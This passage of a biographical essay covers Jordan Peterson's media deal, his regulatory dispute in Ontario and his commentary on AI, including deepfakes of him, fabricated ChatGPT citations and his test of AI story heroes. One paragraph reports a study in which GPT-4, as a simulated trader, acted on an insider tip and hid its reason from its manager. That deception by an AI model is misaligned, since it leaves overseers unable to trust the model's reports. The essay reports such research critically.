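Disputes with Twitter and YouTube also gave Peterson a practical reason to want another outlet. On the day of the launch, Twitter suspended his account over a tweet about the transgender actor Elliot Page, in which he used Page's former name and called Page's doctor a criminal. Peterson said he would rather die than delete the tweet. Twitter restored the account in November, after Elon Musk bought the company. YouTube stopped running advertisements on two of his videos, one of them about the suspension.

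Neither side announced the price. The only public guide is the company's offer to another commentator, Steven Crowder, which Boreing put at $50 million over four years. The offer would have cut Crowder's pay if YouTube or another big platform removed him or stopped his advertising income. Peterson's terms may have been quite different, but Crowder's suggest that The Daily Wire depended on the platforms it criticised.

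It is hard to tell how much Peterson was worth to The Daily Wire. Boreing reported 890,000 paying subscribers in June 2022 and more than a million in November. But the company had also released Matt Walsh's documentary *What Is a Woman?* that June and was spending heavily on other programmes, so the rise cannot all be attributed to Peterson.

The deal still appears to be running in late 2026, although illness has kept Peterson out of public life since June 2025. The Belgian company Beat Venues cancelled his lecture of 31 January 2026 without setting a new date. On 21 June, in a post quoted in The Western Journal's *Dr. Jordan Peterson Gives Health Update, Shares Plan to Keep Reaching Fans* (2026), he said he could not return to podcasting or lecturing and would instead release one old tour lecture a week. The podcast directory Moon FM (2026) lists 11 of these from 9 August to 18 October,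 all promoting DailyWire+. Apple Podcasts' *The Jordan B. Peterson Podcast* page still groups the show with others from The Daily Wire. These sources do not show whether the original contract is in force or the two sides have agreed on something smaller.

For now The Daily Wire has little new material from Peterson to sell. His last new series was *Answer the Call*, in which he and his daughter Mikhaila took calls from people with personal problems. In *What's New On DailyWire+*, the company promoted the series as a return to his roots. In May 2026 the company laid off 13% of its staff, mostly at its Nashville production office, according to TheWrap, and replaced its chief executive. A month later Semafor reported that it was seeking at least $100 million from investors and planning to go public.

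Peterson also took on several projects outside the company. In May 2022 he became chancellor of Ralston College, a small unaccredited liberal arts college in Savannah, Georgia. In 2023 he worked with the British peer Philippa Stroud and the former Australian deputy prime minister John Anderson to help found the Alliance for Responsible Citizenship, which holds international conferences. Peterson Academy, which sells recorded courses by many lecturers, opened in 2024. In late 2026 the Academy advertised 116 courses and 64,844 students on its *How to Think, Not What to Think* page, but did not specify how many students were still paying. His weekly lectures, which are old recordings, now help sell the Academy's subscriptions as well as the company's.

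### The regulator's case

Peterson had kept his licence, so the College of Psychologists of Ontario could still act on complaints about him, as it had in 2018 over his clinical work. In March 2020 its complaints committee considered allegations that his public statements were transphobic, sexist and racist. It made no order, but expressed concern that his manner and tone might reflect poorly on psychology, and advised him to state his opinions respectfully.

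More complaints followed about what he said between January and June 2022. They covered the tweet about Page and two others, in which he called a plus-size swimsuit model "not beautiful" and told someone worried about overpopulation that they were free to leave, as well as the Rogan interview, in which he called a former client vindictive. In November 2022 the committee ordered him to complete a remedial program on professionalism in public statements, with a coach he would have to pay. It found that the profession could reasonably see some of his language as "disgraceful, dishonourable and/or unprofessional", and that he posed a moderate risk of harm by undermining public trust in psychologists. If he refused, he could face a misconduct hearing and possibly lose his licence.

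Peterson asked the courts to overturn the order. He argued that most of the statements were political opinions unrelated to treating patients, and that the committee had given too little weight to his constitutional right to free expression. He called the program re-education. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association, which intervened in the case, was also concerned about regulators policing what professionals say off duty. The College replied that he presented himself to the public as a clinical psychologist, and that members accept the profession's ethical standards when they join.

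In August 2023 three judges of the Ontario Divisional Court unanimously sided with the College and ordered Peterson to pay it $25,000 in costs. They held that professionals keep their right to free expression but take on duties that can limit it. They said he could not speak with the authority of his profession while disowning its obligations. They also found that the College's order had only a minor effect on his speech, because it was meant to improve his conduct and did not stop him from expressing opinions on any subject. The Court of Appeal for Ontario left the ruling in place in January 2024, and that August the Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear the case without giving reasons, as is usual.

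The Divisional Court decided only whether the committee had reached a reasonable decision after weighing free expression against its duty to protect the public, not whether coaching was a good idea. The College's case was strongest on the former client, because people need to trust that a psychologist will not later disparage them to an audience of millions. It was much weaker on the tweet about the swimsuit model, which was rude but seems unlikely to put anyone off seeking therapy. A regulator that disciplines rudeness will also be tempted to notice it more often in people whose politics it dislikes.

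After the Court of Appeal's decision, Peterson said he now had to give in or lose his licence. In December 2024 he said he had moved to the United States, partly because of the dispute with the College. It is unclear whether he ever took the training.

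## How AI entered the commentary

Peterson's first public dispute over AI was about his own voice. In August 2019, a website called NotJordanPeterson let visitors type any sentence and hear a convincing imitation of him say it. The Next Web's *NotJordanPeterson lets you generate uncannily realistic Jordan Peterson sound bites* (2019) reported that the voice came from a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples. The site's owner had trained it on hours of Peterson's speech, and visitors heard a recorded greeting saying that the voice was not his. Several news outlets used the site to make the imitation read feminist texts and obscenities.

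Peterson responded with a long post on his website, calling for "Deep Fake artists" to be stopped by any legal means. The owner of the voice-cloning site disabled it, though he said Peterson was not suing him. Vice's *A Site Faking Jordan Peterson’s Voice Shuts Down After Peterson Decries Deepfakes* argued that a supporter of free speech should be wary of suing people over unflattering imitations. Peterson's position was more consistent than Vice thought, because he had opposed Bill C-16 in the belief that it would dictate what he said, and a cloned voice makes him appear to say things he never said. But a ban that covered a site openly labelled as fake would also cover a lot of parody.

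### Conversations with Jim Keller

Much of what Peterson says about AI comes from his brother-in-law, Jim Keller. Keller designed processors at Apple and AMD, worked on Tesla's Autopilot hardware and by 2022 was chief technical officer of Tenstorrent, which makes AI chips. The two had talked about AI for years before they recorded The Jordan B. Peterson Podcast's *Zeroes and Ones* (2022), a conversation about computing released that July. They recorded another, The Jordan B. Peterson Podcast's *AI* (2022), with Jonathan Pageau, who carves Orthodox icons. It came out on 23 November, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

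In the November episode, transcribed in The Singju Post's *AI*, Keller explains how these systems work. Engineers give a neural network an input, such as a photo, and compare its output with the right answer. They use the error to adjust the numbers inside the network, and repeat this with millions of examples. A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next. To write, it predicts a word, adds it to the text and predicts again.

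Peterson doubted that such a system could understand a story as people do. He said a viewer adopts a character's goals and feels the resulting emotions in their own body, which a computer doesn't have. Keller replied that the body's role was only a theory. A model can predict how a story will go and measure its error, and Keller suggested calling that error the model's emotional state. This is close to Peterson's own work on psychological entropy, but he thought it left out what people want to happen, as opposed to what they expect.

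He also wondered what would happen if someone trained an AI on Shakespeare, Dante and other great Western writers, extracted the gist of each and then took the gist of those gists. He said the result might be biblical. A year later he tried something similar with ChatGPT.

Pageau was the most worried of the three, and asked why people were rushing to build something that could supplant them. Peterson thought AI was unstoppable, because so many people were working on it that removing even a key one would barely slow it down. He worried about AI weapons getting out of control, and about systems that capture people's short-term attention at the expense of what they need. His remedy, as in his books, was for individuals to make ethical choices, which he thought would determine whether AI brought tyranny or abundance. That fits badly with his view that nobody can stop AI, because one engineer's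 choices change little if competition among thousands of people drives the technology. Keller's suggestion that society could decide not to let advertising money drive technology platforms was more practical.

### The talk in London, Ontario

About three months after ChatGPT came out, someone at a book tour talk in London, Ontario, asked Peterson how AI would affect humanity over the next five years. Hummel reported in *Jordan Peterson’s Dire Warning About A.I* that Peterson expected AI to be very destabilising. He imagined a photorealistic fake of a presidential candidate saying something reprehensible, released just before election night. He also described a lonely person falling in love with ChatGPT because nobody else had been willing to have a meaningful conversation with them. By then, Peterson was a consultant on a neuroscience chatbot that its developers were training for medical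 work.

The warning about lonely people partly reversed what he had suggested in November, that people would soon be extraordinarily bored by an AI friend that always agreed with them. He based that view on research about married couples, who choose each other and can leave, but someone with no other company may be much slower to get bored.

Fakes of Peterson were already fooling people. In February 2023 a German Twitter user called Snicklink posted a deepfake of Peterson insulting the German government. According to The Decoder's *German government critics fall for Jordan Peterson deepfake*, critics of the government shared it without realising it was fake. In August 2024 PolitiFact debunked a Facebook video that used altered footage from Joe Rogan's podcast to make Peterson claim that Chinese restaurants served rats. That November, *FAKE Recording Shows Jordan Peterson Discussing Antarctica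 On Joe Rogan Podcast* (Dénommé, 2024) exposed another fake from the same show. Fact-checkers could compare both with the published interview, but they would have no such record for a fake of a private phone call.

By the summer of 2023, Peterson was talking about AI regularly. "We're primitive children on the ethical front with the tools of gods," he said in a clip reported in Mind Matters' *The Bigger the Toy, the Smarter You Ought to Be*.

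### ChatGPT as a research assistant

Peterson's most detailed remarks on AI are in *ChatGPT and the Dawn of Computerized Hyper-Intelligence*, an episode of The Jordan B. Peterson Podcast released on 15 May 2023, in which he talks with Brian Roemmele, an entrepreneur who writes about AI. The transcript on Petersonsphere does not label the speakers, but most of Peterson's remarks are easy to identify because he mentions his brother-in-law, his lectures and his clients.

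Peterson was writing a book about the Bible, and for the previous month he had kept ChatGPT open alongside Google, the Bible Hub website and the University of Toronto's library. He asked it about a sexual episode in an ancient Egyptian papyrus, and about how the story of Noah might relate to the mass extinction of large animals by humans. He said it was like having a team of PhD-level researchers in every field, but found that it moralised about the papyrus until he told it to stop. He compared it to a super-intelligent child, eager to please, raised by the "woke" equivalent of evangelical preachers.

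Some of the references ChatGPT gave Peterson did not exist. He estimated that 85 to 90% were genuine, and said he always looked them up. He could not understand why ChatGPT would invent an article, apologise when he pointed this out and then give him the right one. A language model working from its training alone does not look references up. It produces likely words, and because citations follow a regular format, it can easily combine a real researcher and a real journal with an invented title. When a user complains, the complaint becomes part of the text the model is continuing, which makes an apology and a new reference likely. The new reference is produced in the same way, so it also needs checking.

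His estimate was reasonable for GPT-4, the newer and better version of ChatGPT at the time. In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023), William Walters and Esther Wilder found that 18% of GPT-4's citations were fabricated, compared with 55% of GPT-3.5's. Even if 90% of citations are genuine, a list of ten has about a 65% chance of including at least one fake, assuming the errors are independent, which would be unacceptable from a PhD-level researcher.

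Peterson was less careful with two stories he had heard. He said that patients preferred ChatGPT to the average doctor, and concluded that it passed the Turing test, which a machine passes if people can't tell it from a person in conversation. He probably meant a study that John Ayers and colleagues published that April. In it, health professionals, not patients, compared written answers from ChatGPT and doctors to 195 questions from an online forum, and preferred ChatGPT's in 79% of their evaluations. They judged the quality of the answers, not whether a machine had written them.

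He also said that Google's AI had taught itself a Bangladeshi language in a morning because someone had asked it a question in that language. This seems to be a garbled version of a claim about Bengali on the US television programme *60 Minutes*. Google's researchers had already listed Bengali among the languages in the model's training data. Peterson made a better point when he worried more broadly that a system built only to answer questions might use any means to get an answer, including some its makers would never have thought to forbid.

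### Chatbots made from books

A student of Peterson's had helped him build two apps. One let users put questions to the King James Bible, and they planned to add Milton, Dante and Augustine. The other, not yet released, contained everything Peterson had written as well as transcripts of his lectures, which he put first at a couple of million words and moments later at about 20 million. He thought of this app as a book that adapts to each reader's question. The Bible app troubled him more, because he had no idea what it meant to have a conversation with the "spirit" of the King James Bible.

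Roemmele described two ways to build such an app. The software can search a database of the texts and give the relevant passages to a language model, or developers can train the model on the texts. If the software shows readers the passages it found, they can compare the answer with what Peterson wrote. A model trained to write like him can produce a fluent opinion he never held. The voice site of 2019 had much the same problem, though this time Peterson has given his consent.

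Peterson thought that a model trained on Carl Jung, the mythologist Joseph Campbell and others like them could produce brilliant new insights. He returned to the idea of using AI to find new insights in biblical texts during another episode with Pageau, *Dream Analysis, AI & Fairy Tales*, on The Jordan B. Peterson Podcast. A model may well find a connection that scholars have missed, but readers have to check the texts to tell whether it is real or merely plausible.

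He was also enthusiastic about Roemmele's plan for a private AI that would run on its owner's device and remember everything they read and saw. Keller had said in 2022 that people would soon have their own AI to filter the internet for them. Peterson hoped that personal systems would protect people from companies and governments that track them, because he thought legislators had no chance of keeping up with engineers. Yet by the end of the conversation, he and Roemmele had agreed that people needed a bill of digital rights, which would require legislation.

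### Words without bodies

Peterson called ChatGPT "the ultimate postmodernist" because postmodernists, as he described them, believed that meaning lay only in the relationships between words. He recognised the method from psychology, where the Big Five personality traits also came from word statistics. He called factor analysis, the technique used to identify those traits, a very primitive form of AI.

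Peterson argued that people have several kinds of memory. Semantic memory deals with words, and he thought ChatGPT handled words much as people do. But people also have episodic memory, which replays events as images, and procedural memory, which guides actions. When someone describes how they hurt their hand on a band saw, for example, the listener pictures the accident and then uses the saw differently. For Peterson, understanding is this translation of words into images and images into action. He cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-inventor of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, who had argued in the 1990s that computers would not understand anything without bodies.

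Peterson did not expect machines to stay this way for long. He said a robot that could turn a written command into an image and then act on it would be "damn close to understanding", though it would still lack the emotions and social ties that give words much of their meaning. Two months later Google DeepMind presented RT-2, a model that turns written commands and camera images into a robot's movements.

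Words alone may still teach a system something about the world. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal record of where the pieces were, and when the researchers altered that record, its predicted moves changed to match. Othello is far simpler than carpentry, but the model had learned something about the board from the order of the moves alone.

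Peterson made a similar argument later in the conversation. He said that people have to remember language, so its patterns must reflect the structure of human memory and emotion. He explained archetypes in the same way, as patterns in stories that also have a biological basis. But if text carries that much information about people, a system trained on it is less cut off from human life than he implied in his joke about postmodernists.

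### Whether AI can lie and whether people can understand it

Keller had told Peterson that language models would soon merge with systems that process images. Peterson predicted from this that within a couple of years there would be AI systems "that actually can't lie". He reasoned that scientists state a hypothesis in words and then test it against the world, and that a model that could see as well as people do could check its words against images in the same way.

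Keller was right about the merger, since the leading models now take images as well as text. But a year after Peterson's prediction, *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi et al., 2024) found that four leading models still struggled with basic visual tasks, such as telling whether two circles overlapped or counting how many times two lines crossed.

Better vision would not settle the matter, because people with perfect eyesight also lie. In *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023) had GPT-4 act as a stock trader in a simulation. It traded on an insider tip and then hid the real reason from its manager, which checking its words against images would not have prevented.

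Peterson also said that AI systems were too complex to model and "incomprehensible", so people would understand them no better than they understand each other. Citing Keller, he added that researchers could only occasionally reduce what a system had learned to something like an algorithm. Mises Wire's *Can We Understand AI?* called this nonsensical, because a neural network already is an algorithm and every calculation in it is precisely defined. The "hidden layers" that Roemmele had made sound mysterious are just the layers between the input and the output.

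Those corrections are sound, but they don't address what most people mean by understanding. An engineer could follow every multiplication in a model and still not know why it gave a patient one diagnosis rather than another. *Can We Understand AI?* also argues that the most accurate models must be the most understandable. That does not follow, because a model can make excellent predictions using billions of numbers that nobody has interpreted.

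Researchers have since made progress in interpreting them. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found millions of patterns of activity inside the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet, many of which matched recognisable concepts. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in text and in images, and when the researchers amplified it, the model said it was the bridge. "Incomprehensible" now looks too strong, but Peterson was talking about whole systems, and knowing what single patterns stand for is some way from knowing how they combine to produce an answer.

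### The greatest possible story

In late 2023 Peterson put a version of his question about Shakespeare and Dante to ChatGPT. He described the result in "Christ Prefigured—and the Demons of AI", an excerpt from the draft of *We Who Wrestle with God* that he posted on X. The Other Cheek's *Jordan Peterson's new book* reproduces the excerpt. Peterson wrote that he had shared it with Elon Musk on 25 November. The year must be 2023, because ChatGPT was not yet public on that date in 2022 and the book was already out by that date in 2024. It is unconfirmed whether the passage is in the published book.

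Peterson reasoned that if all stories are variations on one pattern, a system that has learned from enough of them should produce the pattern itself, just as an image system learns what cats have in common. So he asked ChatGPT to "Tell your version, in a thousand words, of the greatest possible story". The hero of its story was a woman named Elara. When he insisted on a male hero, it wrote about Aiden, who discovers a prophecy, gathers companions and defeats a fallen sorcerer. Peterson then made the same request four times in the same tab and four more times after reopening the window, and got a heroine every time. His son, using another account and computer, also got heroines, except for one non-binary hero.

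Peterson concluded that ideologues had added propaganda on top of what the model had learned. He warned of "soulless machine-demons" that would rewrite the story of man, and said that would be no different from the end of humanity.

The repeated prompts show that ChatGPT leaned towards heroines. If men and women had been equally likely, there would have been a 1 in 256 chance of getting eight heroines in a row. But the eight trials were not independent, because earlier answers in a conversation become part of the input for the next one, so one heroine in a tab makes another more likely. Even in eight independent trials, a model that chose a man 30% of the time would produce only heroines about 6% of the time.

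The repeats can't show the cause. Recent fiction in the training text may have had many heroines, and Peterson conceded in a footnote that text weighted towards the present could explain the result. After the initial training, developers adjust a chatbot using people's ratings of its answers, and the raters may have preferred heroines. The developers may have asked for diversity, which is closest to what Peterson suspected. Or the adjustment may have led the model to reuse a few characters. Users have since noticed that chatbots often name heroines Elara.

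Some evidence supports Peterson. Li Lucy and David Bamman's *Gender and Representation Bias in GPT-3 Generated Stories* (2021) found more male than female characters in stories by an earlier OpenAI model that had not gone through this kind of adjustment. Nina Beguš's *Experimental Narratives* (2024) compared stories by people with 80 by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and found the models' stories more progressive about gender. In February 2024 Google paused Gemini's generation of pictures of people after users got pictures of racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers. Google admitted that it had tuned the system to show a range of people without allowing for cases where that made no sense. So developers do sometimes intervene as Peterson suspected, though Google's case looks more like clumsiness than a plan to rewrite the story of man.

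Peterson also told ChatGPT that the classic hero is male, and asked whether its choice had anything to do with programming beyond what it had learned from texts. The answer cited "a commitment to diverse storytelling" but denied that gender affected its decisions. Peterson took the first part as an admission and the second as a lie. But a language model has no record of its own training to consult. It produces an explanation the same way it produces a story, by continuing the text plausibly, and Peterson's question had already suggested one, so neither part of the answer is reliable without outside evidence.

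For a proper test, researchers would start a new conversation for every story, keep the model version and settings the same, and collect several hundred stories. They would vary the wording, because "greatest" and "your version" invite the model to choose, while "typical" is a request for the pattern Peterson wanted. Most importantly, they would give the model the same prompts before and after its developers adjusted it. Outsiders could not do this with ChatGPT, but they could with Llama 2, which Meta had released in both adjusted and unadjusted versions that July. If heroines became common only after the adjustment, that would be strong evidence that the adjustment caused the change. To find out whether anyone intended it, researchers would still need the developers' instructions to their raters.

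Even then, Peterson would have to say what result would count against his theory. If a language model extracts the true pattern of stories, the heroines it writes are evidence about that pattern. Peterson presented Aiden, a hero he had asked to be male, as the archetype and attributed the heroine Elara to tampering. Critics of *Maps of Meaning* had similarly complained that no story could prove its theory wrong.

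According to a summary by Shortform, Peterson also discussed ideological bias in AI tools on the comedian Theo Von's podcast and suggested ways to use the tools cautiously.

### The interview with Elon Musk

In a July 2024 interview, Musk told Peterson that Google co-founder Larry Page expected everyone to upload their minds to computers eventually, though Musk added that he might be misstating Page's view. Peterson replied that there was "not much difference between that and the death of humanity", according to Faithwire (2024). This fits Peterson's argument that understanding needs a body, but it fits less well with his remark to Roemmele a year earlier that there was more of him on his hard drive than in himself, which he said was not really a joke.

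Musk was about to release two new models, Grok 2 and Grok 3. Mind Matters' *Musk Wants to Use AI to Understand the Universe. Will it Work?* (2024) reported his aim of building an AI that helps people understand the universe. Peterson's remark was about a hypothetical future, not about Grok or any other model then in use. His detailed criticisms concern the 2023 versions of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. He has been ill and out of public life since June 2025, while much more capable models have replaced both.
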